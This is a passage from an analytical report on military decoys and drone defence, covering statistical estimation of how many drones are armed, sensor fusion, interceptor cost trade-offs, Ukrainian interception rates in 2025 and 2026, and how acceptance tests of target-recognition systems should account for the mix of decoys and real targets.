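In the example with new decoys, about three of 50 inspected wrecks would be real. The 95% confidence intervals would then be roughly 2% to 16% for precision and 1% to 6% for prevalence, so 50 inspections are enough to rule out the adjusted count's estimate of 27%.

Showing that real targets are very rare takes more inspections. If inspectors find no real targets among n objects, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n. With none in 50, the limit is 6%. In the earlier example of a $500,000 missile protecting something worth $50 million, shooting stopped being worthwhile when fewer than 1.3% of the drones were armed. A defender would need to inspect about 230 wrecks in a row without finding a warhead to safely conclude that the share was that low.

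These figures assume a random sample, which is hard to get because an armed drone may explode and leave little to identify. If investigators can classify 90% of fallen decoys but only 45% of fallen armed drones, a raid in which 60% of the drones were armed will appear to have been 43% armed. Investigators can reduce this bias by choosing radar tracks at random, searching for the wreck from each one, and recording how often they find nothing. An attacker striking behind enemy lines usually cannot inspect what it hit, and may count a dummy as a kill after seeing video of it burning.

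Inspections can also check an intelligence estimate. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, proposes a test for a correction fixed in advance. Suppose a defender assumes that half the drones are armed and then receives a report that only 20% are. The defender starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, for each armed wreck and by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, for each decoy. If the score exceeds 20, the defender accepts the correction. If half the drones really are armed, the chance of ever accepting the correction is at most 5%, however often the defender checks the score.

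If 20% of the drones are armed, as the report says, the test takes about 16 wrecks. If only 5% are armed, it takes about eight, so the defender would accept the 20% figure sooner even though it is four times too high. Choi warns that passing the test supports the direction of a correction but does not measure its size. The evidence for the method's performance comes from simulations.

### Production figures and planted targets

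Intelligence on factories gives an estimate of the armed share before a raid begins. Russia's production plan for 2026 implied that 55% of its long-range drones would be armed. If the planned numbers of armed drones and decoys could each be off by 20% in either direction, the armed share could be anywhere from 44% to 64%. More reports from the same source would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty does not come from sampling.

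Production also differs from use, because factory output may take weeks or months to reach the front and the attacker can store decoys for one large raid. By November 2026, Russia was probably launching far fewer decoys than its plan implied. Production figures are better for setting an upper limit on how many decoys the enemy can have than for estimating the mix on a given night.

The sensing side can measure its error rates directly by planting objects whose identity it knows. Airport X-ray systems do this by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags and recording how many the screeners catch. A military unit could insert recorded images of launchers into a drone's video, or fly the drone over its own vehicles. After the operator has decided and before anyone fires, the software must reveal which targets were planted.

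If a recogniser flags 80 of 100 planted targets, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. At 20 planted targets a day, the test takes five days. The result applies only to targets that look like the planted ones, so a test using images of launchers in old paint will not show how well the recogniser detects launchers with new camouflage.

Planted decoys would correct the more serious error. Suppose the sensing side captures one of the new decoys and shows it to the recogniser 100 times in varied conditions. The recogniser flags it 30 times, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.30, and adjusting the count with that rate gives the correct prevalence of 2%. But with only 100 trials, the rate has a margin of error of 9 points, so prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 15%. With 1,000 trials, the upper end falls to about 6%. The true uncertainty is larger,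 because repeated views of one decoy do not show how much the false-alarm rate varies between decoys.

### Changing the mix faster than the sensing side can measure it

Much of the research on changing data assumes that the correct answers arrive quickly. *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift* (2026), for example, estimates the current class shares from recent labels, and its software receives the true label after each prediction. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls immediate labels unrealistic. It also covers short evaluation periods in which a rare class disappears and some measures would require dividing by zero. A detection rate, for instance, cannot be calculated for a night with no confirmed real target.

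If investigators identify ten wrecks a day and each takes two days, a sample of 50 describes raids two to seven days old. If the enemy tosses a coin each night to decide whether 20% or 80% of its drones will be armed, the sample will average about 50%, which is 30 points away from the true share every night.

An enemy that knows about the delay can exploit it more deliberately. It could pay for a week of raids made up almost entirely of decoys, until the defender estimates from its inspections that 5% of the drones are armed. A defender with a break-even prevalence of 10% would then hold fire, and the enemy could send 100 armed drones the next night. Holding fire is therefore safe only if the defender has reason to believe that tonight's raid resembles last week's.

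The crew can see what share of objects the recogniser flags during the raid, and Lipton and colleagues show how to use that share to detect a change without any labels. If the recogniser normally flags 18% of objects but flags 31% of 300 tonight, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, so the crew knows that something has changed. But the recogniser would flag the same share if 27% of the objects were real and the decoys were the old ones as it would if 2% were real and the decoys were new, so the crew would still not know whether to fire more or less.

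## Telling decoys apart and making mistakes cheaper

Besides estimating how many of the objects are real, the sensing side can gather more evidence about each one or use cheaper weapons so that a wrong shot costs less. The deceiving side can respond to both.

### Combining sensors

A second sensor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If the errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply:

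odds after both alarms = odds before them × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

Suppose there are 100 real targets and 1,000 decoys, and each of two sensors flags 90% of the targets and 10% of the decoys. One sensor alone raises 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 47%. If the sensing side acts only when both sensors agree, it gets 81 correct alarms and 10 false ones. The combined likelihood ratio is 81 and precision rises to 89%, but the sensing side misses 19 targets instead of 10.

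Independence is a strong assumption, because a decoy maker who knows about both sensors will try to fool both. The table shows what happens as the errors on decoys overlap.

| Decoys that fool the second sensor, among those that fool the first | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| 50% | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| 100% | 81 | 100 | 45% |

In the last row the second sensor makes things worse, because it removes nine correct alarms and no false ones. Adding more sensors of the same kind helps less than it seems. If half of the decoys that fool the first sensor also fool the second, and half of those that fool both also fool a third, requiring all three to agree gives 73 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 74% of alarms are correct. Two independent sensors give more correct alarms and fewer false ones. A thermal camera is therefore usually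 a better purchase than another video camera.

Requiring every sensor to agree is also needlessly strict when there are three good ones. If the three sensors are independent and detection by any two is enough, they catch 97 of the 100 targets with 28 false alarms, a precision of 78%.

Decoy makers have already responded to multiple sensors. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* describes inflatable tanks that imitate a real tank's shape, heat and radar echo. It is unclear which side pays more for this step. A sensor can be reused every night, but a heater is lost with its decoy. At invented prices, adding a $200 heater to each of the 50,000 decoy drones Russia planned for 2026 would cost $10 million a year, while giving 1,000 crews a $5,000 thermal camera each would cost $5 million once. However, a dummy tank that stands in a field for months spreads the cost of its heater over many inspections.

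### What a sensor can measure

The strength of a radar echo is easy to fake, so researchers also look at how the echo changes. *Feature Based on Detection of Aviation Decoy Targets* deals with aircraft that tow decoys or release chaff, a cloud of reflective strips, and notes that echo strength alone often cannot separate the aircraft from these decoys. It uses clues such as micro-Doppler, the small frequency shifts that moving parts add to an echo. A chaff cloud has no spinning engine blades, but a Gerbera has a propeller, so this clue would help against it only if its propeller differs measurably from a Shahed's. Likewise, microphones can separate the two drones only if their engines sound different. Radio signals can mislead, since some Russian decoys transmit live video.

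Several views of the same object can reveal a flaw that isn't visible in just one. *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys*, the vendor ICEYE's account of its own product, attributes the company's success in recognising decoys to image quality, repeated satellite radar passes at different angles, and recognition software trained on many such images.

The sensing side can also provoke a reaction. Maurin recounts using the radio near Pokrovsk in January 2025 to pose as a Ukrainian soldier calling for help from a trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers and an unarmed person coming out of a bunker there, which revealed who held the position. No one would have come out of an empty dummy position. The trick takes few resources, but an enemy who suspects it can order its troops to stay still.

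Published tests of automatic recognition rarely measure how often a system mistakes a decoy for a real target. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring this in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*. They used a drone to photograph scale models of metal and plastic tanks, metal and plastic missile vehicles, and a jeep. One camera measured heat, another split red and near-infrared light into 25 bands, and a third measured polarisation, which depends partly on an object's material. A separate neural network processed each camera's images. The system accepted an object if the results from at least two networks matched, or if one network's result had a very high confidence score.

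Individually, the cameras scored between 73% and 77% on mean average precision, which averages detection quality over the five classes. Together they scored 83%, mostly because they found more vehicles. The detection rate rose to 70%, from 62% for the best single camera, while precision was 90%, within the range of the single cameras. The cameras failed in different places. The thermal camera missed a metal tank, since bare metal gives off little heat radiation, and the 25-band camera misclassified patches of woodland as a plastic tank.

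Plastic vehicles made up about 42% of the labelled vehicle images, so the test was much easier than one with ten decoys per target. The 90% score also counts plastic tanks correctly labelled "plastic tank" as successes, and the paper does not report how often the system called plastic vehicles metal. The result is good evidence for combining different sensors, but it does not show how likely a flagged tank is to be real. The combination was also sensitive to small misalignments between the cameras, and without a correction for them the score fell to 26%.

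NextGen Defense reports a larger gain for Chinese torpedo software trained with two networks, one inventing fake sonar signatures and the other trying to detect them. Detection of real targets rose from about 61% to more than 80%, even against advanced decoys. If the software mistook as many decoys for real targets as before, an 80% detection rate would raise the likelihood ratio by a factor of only 1.3. To waste fewer attacks, the torpedo would mainly need a lower false-alarm rate.

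### Checking in stages

Some tests are too slow or expensive to use on everything, so the sensing side can run a faster or less expensive test first and use the second test only on the objects that the first one flags. In the same example of 100 targets and 1,000 decoys, if the second test is a five-minute inspection by a small drone, inspecting everything would take 92 hours of flying. Inspecting only the 190 objects that the first sensor flagged would take 16 hours and give the same 81 correct alarms and 10 false ones as using both sensors on every object.

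A target that fails the first test never gets the second, so the first threshold should usually be lenient. If the first sensor's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a lower threshold could pass 98% of targets and 31% of decoys. The drones would then find 88 targets instead of 81, but would need 34 hours and raise 31 false alarms.

The deceiving side can exploit the delay. UNITED24 Media's *How this 100-year-old war trick is outsmarting Russian drones in Ukraine* reports that crews can set up most inflatable dummies within minutes and move them often. Each move forces the sensing side to repeat the inspection, which probably takes more resources than moving the dummy.

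In the air the delay can be decisive, and fast drones can leave no time for a careful second look. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*, cites a lawmaker who said the newest jet-powered model may reach 1,000 km/h. During a 30-second check, the early Shahed covers 1.5 kilometres and the new jet would cover more than eight. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut the time that mobile gun crews, who shoot at drones from trucks, have to react from about a minute to six seconds.

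In missile defence, a defender who can wait gets an unusually good second test. When objects re-enter the atmosphere, the air slows a light decoy balloon much more than a heavy warhead. But by then little time remains to shoot, and each battery can protect only a small area.

### Cheaper shots

Interceptor drones reduce the cost of each mistake rather than the number of mistakes. A Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500 and a Patriot missile more than $3 million, according to Just Security, a US law and policy journal. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) puts the price of a missile fired by NASAMS, a medium-range system, at slightly over $1 million. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council says more than 60% of interceptor-drone missions succeed.

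The table uses the earlier formula for break-even prevalence, with the Council's figure of 60% for the interceptor drone's kill probability and an assumed 80% for the missiles.

| Weapon | Armed drone would do $100,000 of damage | $1 million | $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone, $3,000 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| NASAMS missile, $1 million | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 12.5% |
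| Patriot missile, $3 million | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 37.5% |

If interceptors are cheap enough, shooting at everything can be better than trying to identify the decoys first. Suppose 100 armed drones and 1,000 decoys approach, and each armed drone would do $1 million of damage. Sending a $3,000 interceptor at every object costs $3.3 million and destroys 60 armed drones. Shooting only at the 91 objects that two independent sensors both flag costs about $0.3 million but destroys only 49. Shooting selectively therefore saves about $3 million in interceptors but lets through 11 more armed drones, which do about $11 million of damage.

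If each missile costs $1 million and each drone would do $10 million of damage, the sensors are essential. Shooting at everything would cost $1.1 billion and prevent $800 million of damage. Shooting only at the 91 objects the sensors flag would cost $91 million and prevent about $650 million. Better recognition is therefore worth the most to crews with the most expensive weapons.

Shooting at everything requires enough interceptors in the right places. Ukraine's procurement agency delivered nearly 950 interceptor drones a day in December 2025, according to ArmyInform's *Almost 950 per day* (2025). The largest raid Welsch records by May 2026 had 948 drones in 24 hours. One day's deliveries could in principle have met that raid with one interceptor per drone, but only if crews were waiting along every route. Expensive missiles are far scarcer. Just Security reports that Ukraine used about 700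 PAC-3 missiles in four winter months, more than the roughly 600 Lockheed Martin made in a year.

At a 60% success rate, a $2,500 interceptor costs about $4,200 per drone destroyed. A Shahed costs at least $35,000, according to an estimate in Air Force Times, so Russia pays about eight times as much as Ukraine. The comparison is close for decoys. Ukraine would pay more if a Gerbera costs $2,000 to $3,000, the price given earlier, but Russia could pay more under Maurin's looser figure of "below $10,000".

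Guns are cheap to fire but have a short range. In *From laser to F-16 cannon*, Katola (2026) describes six ways Ukraine shot down jet-powered drones within 13 days, including a fighter's cannon, a ground robot and a laser. A presidential adviser said it was too early to discuss mass production of the laser.

Jamming uses no ammunition, and it could also help defenders tell decoys from armed drones if Russia fits jam-resistant antennas only to the armed ones and the decoys go off course first. Russia is responding by improving the armed drones. Welsch reports that Russia still obtains modern antennas despite alleged Chinese export restrictions, and that the jet-powered Geran-4 can keep tracking a target after losing contact with its operator.

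### Looking before the second shot

A crew that wants two chances at each drone can send two interceptors at once, or send one, check the result and send another only if the first missed. Armed forces call the second method shoot-look-shoot. If each interceptor has a 60% chance of destroying its target, both methods destroy 84% of the drones, but against 200 drones, sending two at once uses 400 interceptors and shoot-look-shoot uses 280 on average.

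The check can also correct a mistaken identification. Suppose half of the 200 drones are decoys and the interceptors' cameras expose 90% of the decoys that the interceptors miss. The crews then send second interceptors at only four of the 40 surviving decoys, and the total falls to 244 interceptors.

The saving is larger against nuclear missiles. In the earlier example of four warheads and 16 identical decoys, firing two interceptors at each object used 40 of the 44 American interceptors. Shoot-look-shoot would use 24 on average, with the same 85% chance of stopping all four warheads. This assumes that the defence can always tell whether the first shot destroyed its target. If it wrongly recorded 10% of the warheads that survived the first shot as destroyed, the chance of stopping all four would fall to 79%.

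Fast drones defeat this method too. Suppose a drone crosses a 30-kilometre defended zone and each shot and check takes two minutes. At 185 km/h, the defenders have time for four attempts. At 600 km/h they have time for one, and at 1,000 km/h the drone leaves the zone before they complete the first. Mukhina reports that the lawmaker thinks the fastest drones require missiles as well as interceptor drones. Using missiles would make mistakes expensive again.

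It is not known which side pays more for this step. Welsch describes a shortage of Russian-made jet engines that forces Russia to buy expensive ones from China. Ukraine has to develop new interceptors. By late August 2026 it had tested four and wanted thousands of units, as Culverwell (2026) reported in *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds*.

### Interception rates in 2025 and 2026

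Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones fell from 98% in February 2025 to as low as 80% that October, according to an issue of Welsch's monitor quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%*. It recovered to 91.5% in May 2026, which Welsch credits to better coordination and interceptor drones. Air Force Times reports that interceptor drones accounted for a third of all aerial targets destroyed over Ukraine, and for more than 70% of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv in February. One model, the P1-Sun, had destroyed more than 3,000 Shaheds in 2026 by late April, according to a defence ministry adviser quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026).

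The headline of Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* cannot be right if the rate was already above 80%. The minister it quotes said that the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones had doubled, which could happen even if the total interception rate did not change.

Results against jet-powered drones have been lower and more erratic. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reports the 84% record at the end of September. But about a third of the jets got through in October, according to Katola. Murdoch's *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (2026) gives nearly 60% for the Geran-4, with 80% in some attacks. Vivdych gives 77% for all jets in the last week of November. These figures cover different periods and models, and the September record includes drones that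 Ukraine jammed as well as those it shot down. They suggest improvement during the autumn, but a single good raid is weak evidence of a trend.

The rates do not separate armed drones from decoys, so they do not measure how well crews tell the two apart. Russia also changed what it launched, firing 253 cruise missiles in July 2026, up from 82 in June. Ukraine stopped 68% of the July missiles. Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, had said that interceptor drones would save other air-defence weapons for cruise and ballistic missiles. Welsch estimates that drones' share of the total destruction fell from about 40% in 2025 to 28% in July 2026.

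### Factories and hardened targets

Destroying decoys before launch would avoid the need to recognise them. The monitor quoted by Unmanned Airspace concluded that Ukrainian strikes on factories and suppliers had limited Russian drone production, and that launches had declined since August 2025. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII*, counts 5,131 launches in December, 6% fewer than in November. But Russia launched a record number the following May, and Welsch then left open whether the strikes had a lasting effect. By August, Ukrainian military intelligence thought that Russia could produce about 11,000 drones a month, including decoys.

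Decoys are also a poor target for such a campaign because a workshop can build their foam or plywood bodies almost anywhere. Strikes on makers of engines and electronics should do more damage, and those parts also go into armed drones. Russia can respond by dispersing its production. Welsch credits Ukraine's early dispersal of factories with limiting the effect of Russian attacks. The cost to each side of another round of strikes and repairs is unknown.

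A defender can instead make its own sites harder to damage, so that missing an armed drone matters less. If a concrete shelter cuts the expected damage from $10 million to $1 million, the defender no longer needs to consider firing a $1 million missile, but a $3,000 interceptor is still worth sending if one drone in 200 is armed. Spreading power generation over many small plants has a similar effect. Shmyhal, as energy minister in 2026, asked for protective structures and modular heating plants. The attacker can respond with heavier weapons. The Banderol, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile, costs a tenth as much as a Patriot interceptor and carries twice the explosive of an ordinary Russian long-range drone, so a shelter built to withstand a Shahed may not withstand it.

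### Armed decoys and disguised weapons

Once the defender learns to ignore decoys, the attacker has a reason to arm a few of them. With $3,000 interceptors, ignoring decoys becomes a mistake if more than one in 200 carries a warhead that would do $1 million of damage, or if more than one in 20 carries a small explosive charge that would do $100,000. Arming decoys costs the defender more than the attacker, because for every 200 decoys the attacker buys one warhead and the defender has to spend $600,000 on interceptors. Some Russian decoys already carry small charges, as described earlier.

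The deceiving side can also make its real weapons look like decoys. Suppose a recogniser flags 90 of 100 real launchers and 10 of 100 wooden dummies. The enemy then covers half of the real launchers with painted boards, so that the recogniser classifies them as it would dummies. It now flags only 50 real launchers, but precision falls only from 90% to 83%, so someone watching precision alone would hardly notice that it missed 40 more launchers. Boards and paint are cheap, whereas the sensing side has to reinspect everything it had dismissed. However, a disguise that takes time to remove may also delay the launcher's own fire.

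Houthi forces have attacked ships with uncrewed fishing boats, and some attack boats carried dummies to imitate a crew (Reifschneider, 2026). In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider tests whether movement can expose a disguised boat after a camera has labelled it harmless. One check flags boats that travel faster than is normal for their type, and another flags boats that approach a protected site unusually quickly. Reifschneider took real tracks of harmless boats on the US coast and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack.

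The approach check flagged 94–95% of supposed pleasure boats that headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles. The speed check flagged only about 12% of them. An attacker can avoid both checks by spiralling inwards. When 30 boats did this at 20 knots from 12 nautical miles out, the two checks together caught one, but the approach took 70 minutes, about twice as long as a direct run. The checks usually caught boats that started closer, spiralled in and turned towards the site at the last mile, and the median warning was half a minute.

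The checks thus delay the attacker but also produce false alarms for the defender. Together they flagged 4.9% of all harmless boats but 12.3% of pleasure boats, the most plausible disguise for a fast weapon. If one pleasure boat in 1,000 were a weapon making a direct run at those speeds, fewer than 1% of the alerts on pleasure boats would be real.

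## What acceptance tests can and cannot promise

An acceptance test is the trial a buyer runs before taking delivery of a system. If the buyer reports a recogniser's results as one number, such as 90% precision, that number can be correct for the test and still predict performance in the field poorly, because it depends on how many decoys the testers put out.

### The mix behind a test result

Suppose two recognisers each detect 90% of real targets. Recogniser A flags 20% of decoys and recogniser B flags 1%.

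| | Test set | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision in the test | Precision with ten decoys per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 200 targets, 100 decoys | 180 | 20 | 90% | 31% |
| **B** | 100 targets, 1,000 decoys | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90% |

A buyer whose contract asks only for 90% precision would accept both.

Easy mixes can arise without any intention to mislead. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, explain that when examples of one class are rare, researchers often keep all of them and discard most of the common class. Precision calculated directly on such a set is too optimistic. They give a correction that needs no new trials:

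adjusted precision = (a × correct alarms) / (a × correct alarms + b × false alarms)

Here a is the prevalence in the field divided by the prevalence in the test, and b is the share of non-targets in the field divided by their share in the test. For recogniser A with ten decoys per target, a is 0.136 and b is 2.73, which gives 31%, as in the table.

The correction is only as reliable as the count of false alarms. If recogniser B had faced just 100 decoys and flagged one, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. Its precision with ten decoys per target could then be anywhere from 62% to almost 100%.

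Some published results omit numbers needed for the correction. A detection rate alone, like the one for the Chinese torpedo software, is not enough. The 90% precision from the drone test on model vehicles can't be corrected without a count of the plastic vehicles mistaken for metal ones.

Brabec and Machlica recommend making the test set resemble the real distribution as closely as possible. This is good advice for a hospital, where a random sample of last year's patients will probably resemble next year's. An enemy, however, can change the mix of decoys and targets, and has a reason to do so if a recogniser copes well with last year's mix. Suppose testers draw thousands of objects at random from last year's missions, when the enemy put out one decoy per target. They would correctly measure recogniser B's precision as 99%, with a small margin of error that accounts only for chance in the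 sampling. If the enemy then moves to 100 decoys per target, precision falls to 47%.

A realistic mix can also make the measurement less reliable. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) reports experiments in which measured precision fluctuated considerably when prevalence was low. A random sample of 1,000 objects at a prevalence of 1% contains only about ten targets, too few to measure a detection rate well. When an enemy can change the mix, testers should therefore include enough targets and decoys to measure each error rate well, then calculate precision for many possible mixes.

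### What a test can report instead

The table shows part of a more useful report, with invented results. The last column gives the number of non-targets per real launcher at which precision falls to 90%, if that kind of non-target is the only one present.

| Object | Trials | Flagged | Share flagged | 95% confidence interval | Number per launcher at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real launcher** | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85–94% | |
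| **Unheated inflatable** | 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.2–2.9% | 10 |
| **Heated wooden dummy** | 50 | 15 | 30% | 18–45% | 0.3 |
| **Clutter** | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.03–0.23% | 100 |

The false-alarm rate across all 5,350 non-targets would be 0.4%, which would hide how well the heated dummy works as a decoy. One such dummy for every three launchers is enough to lower precision to 90%.

The last column comes from rearranging the precision formula:

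maximum non-targets per target = (detection rate / false-alarm rate) × (1 − lowest acceptable precision) / lowest acceptable precision

With a detection rate of 90% and a precision floor of 90%, the recogniser is allowed 0.1 false alarms per launcher. Five inflatables per launcher produce 0.05 false alarms, and 20 pieces of clutter produce another 0.02. The remaining 0.03 allows one heated dummy for every ten launchers. If inflatables were the only source of false alarms, the limit would be ten per launcher. A cautious buyer would use the upper end of the confidence interval for each false-alarm rate, which cuts that limit to about three.

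A test report can also include a curve of precision against prevalence, so a commander can look up the precision for the latest estimate of the enemy's mix of targets and decoys. Precision is 99% with one inflatable per launcher, 90% with ten and 47% with 100. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how to take the precision measured at each detection rate with one ratio of targets to non-targets and calculate it for another ratio, so one test can supply the curves for every threshold.

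The area under the ROC curve is a poor acceptance measure because most of it covers false-alarm rates that no user would accept. With ten decoys per target, precision can reach 90% only if the false-alarm rate is about 1% or less, so about 99% of the area is irrelevant. Brabec and Machlica plot ROC curves for two classifiers on a task with 1,000 negatives per positive. The classifier with the larger area performs worse at the low false-alarm rates that matter for this task.

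Staffing depends on the number of false alarms per hour. If a drone passes 2,000 pieces of clutter and 20 heated dummies in an hour, the recogniser in the table raises about eight false alarms, six of them on dummies. If the drone searches ten square kilometres in that hour, the rate is 0.8 false alarms per square kilometre. The report has to state the search speed and the density of each kind of object so that readers can convert the figure for another area.

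### How many decoy trials are enough

With ten decoys per target and a detection rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate must not exceed 1% if precision is to stay at 90%. A recogniser with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of making no errors in n independent decoy trials, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. Completing 299 trials without an error therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. With 100 decoys per target, the limit is 0.1%, and the test needs 2,995 trials without an error.

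A test that permits no errors will often fail a good recogniser. One with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Testers can allow one error if they run 473 trials, two if they run 628, and three if they run 773. The same recogniser has a 46% chance of passing the 773-trial test. A supplier that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a recogniser that is much better than the requirement.

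All these numbers assume independent trials. Ten seconds of video contains about 300 frames, but if the recogniser rejects a dummy because of a visible seam, it will probably reject it in every frame. The video is then closer to one trial than to 300, and one success in one trial is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 95%. Survey statisticians use an approximate correction:

effective trials = views / (1 + (views per decoy − 1) × correlation between views of the same decoy)

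If testers view each of ten dummies 30 times and the correlation between views of the same dummy is 0.5, the 300 views are worth about 19 independent trials. Even with no errors in the test, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, and precision with ten decoys per target could be as low as 38%. Testers get more information by moving the dummies to new sites, changing the weather and the viewing angle, and having different crews set them up. Buying more dummies helps less if a factory makes them all alike.

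The average over these conditions can also mislead. Suppose the recogniser flags a dummy 0.2% of the time in daylight and 8% of the time at dusk, when a warm dummy stands out against cooling ground. If a tenth of the trials take place at dusk, the average is 0.98%, just within the limit. An enemy who discovers the weakness can switch on the heaters only at dusk. With ten decoys per target, precision would then fall to 53%. Each condition that the enemy can choose needs its own limit and trials.

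None of this applies to a decoy type that was absent from the test. The 299 trials measure how often the recogniser flags an unheated inflatable, and the enemy can stop using unheated inflatables. Testers can ask a separate team to build new types and keep them secret from the developers. If the recogniser copes with ten such types, that is useful evidence that it doesn't need to have seen a decoy type before. But the enemy's designers may have better materials and different ideas, so no number of trials with the team's decoys can guarantee how the recogniser will perform against the enemy's.

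### Testing the crew and the weapons together

Calculating precision for other mixes assumes that the recogniser treats each object the same way however many others are present. Several earlier examples break this assumption. A radar that sets its own threshold can lose a real echo when a false one appears nearby, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Testers who show a crew equal numbers of real and decoy drones will probably overestimate how many of the real ones the crew would find when decoys outnumber them ten to one.

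CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with performance in operations. For example, ten air defence crews that can engage 50 objects in ten minutes will look equally good against 20 objects or 40, and the weakness appears only when testers send more than 50. A saturation trial should therefore increase the size of the raid until the defence fails. It should use the normal number of crews and interceptors, and the crews should not be told the mix of decoys and armed drones. Testers should record the share of armed drones destroyed, how long each alert waited and how many interceptors were left at the end.

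Acceptance tests provide little statistical certainty about how often the defence collapses, because the crews, weather and plan are the same throughout a raid. Testers therefore have to count a raid of 200 drones as one trial. If the defence survives ten such raids, the chance of collapse in the next could still be as high as 26%.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, the usual way to train a target recogniser, and doesn't yet apply to generative AI. Test strategies must include measures "such as accuracy, precision, and recall" (recall is the detection rate) and explain how testers will derive other measures to suit the mission.

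The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions "over a specific dataset", but it does not require testers to report how precision would change with a different mix of decoys and targets. The words "prevalence" and "decoy" do not appear in it. Test data should be "operationally representative", but when the enemy sets the ratio of decoys to targets, many ratios could be representative.

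Other provisions would help against decoys. Testers must keep an independent dataset that the developers never see, and it must include examples unlike those in the training data. Testers could add new decoys to it. Live-fire tests must include evasion, which the manual defines as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system. A wooden decoy radar arguably fits that definition, but a tester could also satisfy the rule with altered images alone.

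Guidebooks carry less force than manuals. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, they help practitioners carry out the department's requirements, which manuals set out. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closer to addressing prevalence, though it doesn't use the word. It warns that accuracy can be misleading when the event to be detected is rare, and that performance can drift when an adversary responds to US tactics. It also advises testers to check that each category is as frequent in the data as in the mission.

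These two pieces of advice conflict when the adversary responds by changing the frequencies. For drift, the guidebook recommends continuing to monitor the system and retraining it if necessary, but this works only after the change has happened. Its section on developing and assessing machine-learning models does not discuss decoys. Elsewhere it tells testers to plan for differences between average and worst-case behaviour, which could expose a weakness like the one at dusk.

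The rules are fairly new. Federal News Network reported that a 2023 study by the US National Academies found the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI nearly as rigorously as its other weapons. That finding did not address the mix of objects in the tests.

It is uncertain how strictly the department will apply the rules. Its January 2026 AI strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). A manual is department policy, not law, so the board can probably waive parts of it. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Automatic target recognition was among the uses that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examined for *Artificial Intelligence*.

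Independent oversight is also thin for weapons that the Pentagon wants quickly. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In February 2026 the office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 projects on one fast-track route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Those projects include weapons of every kind, so the figure does not show how many recognisers go without its review.

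### Decoys in missile-defence trials

DOT&E has criticised missile-defence tests for much the same gaps. Its *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of the annual report for the 2025 fiscal year, concludes that the system protecting the US homeland has shown it can stop a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures", a category that includes decoys. The public chapter does not specify which countermeasures the tests used or how many accompanied each warhead, so it cannot be used to predict how the system would perform against more of them.

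The office found that flight tests, ground tests and simulations had covered too narrow a range of realistic countermeasures, jamming, debris and raid sizes. The Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to reproduce a realistic attack. DOT&E has also warned since 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than the agency develops targets and computer models to represent them.

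It recommends "parametric" threats, whose properties testers can vary step by step. With balloon decoys, they might change the temperature, radar echo and number released. They could then find the point where the defence starts to fail, which is more informative than a pass against one fixed design.

In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's overall test plan because it lacked the resources for future flight tests. The agency has since received the money to replace one major test ship and part of the money to replace a second, but does not expect them to be fully operational until fiscal years 2030 and 2031. It also stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole system in 2024 and did not resume funding it in 2025. DOT&E concluded that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one.

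### Cost, endless scenarios and secrecy

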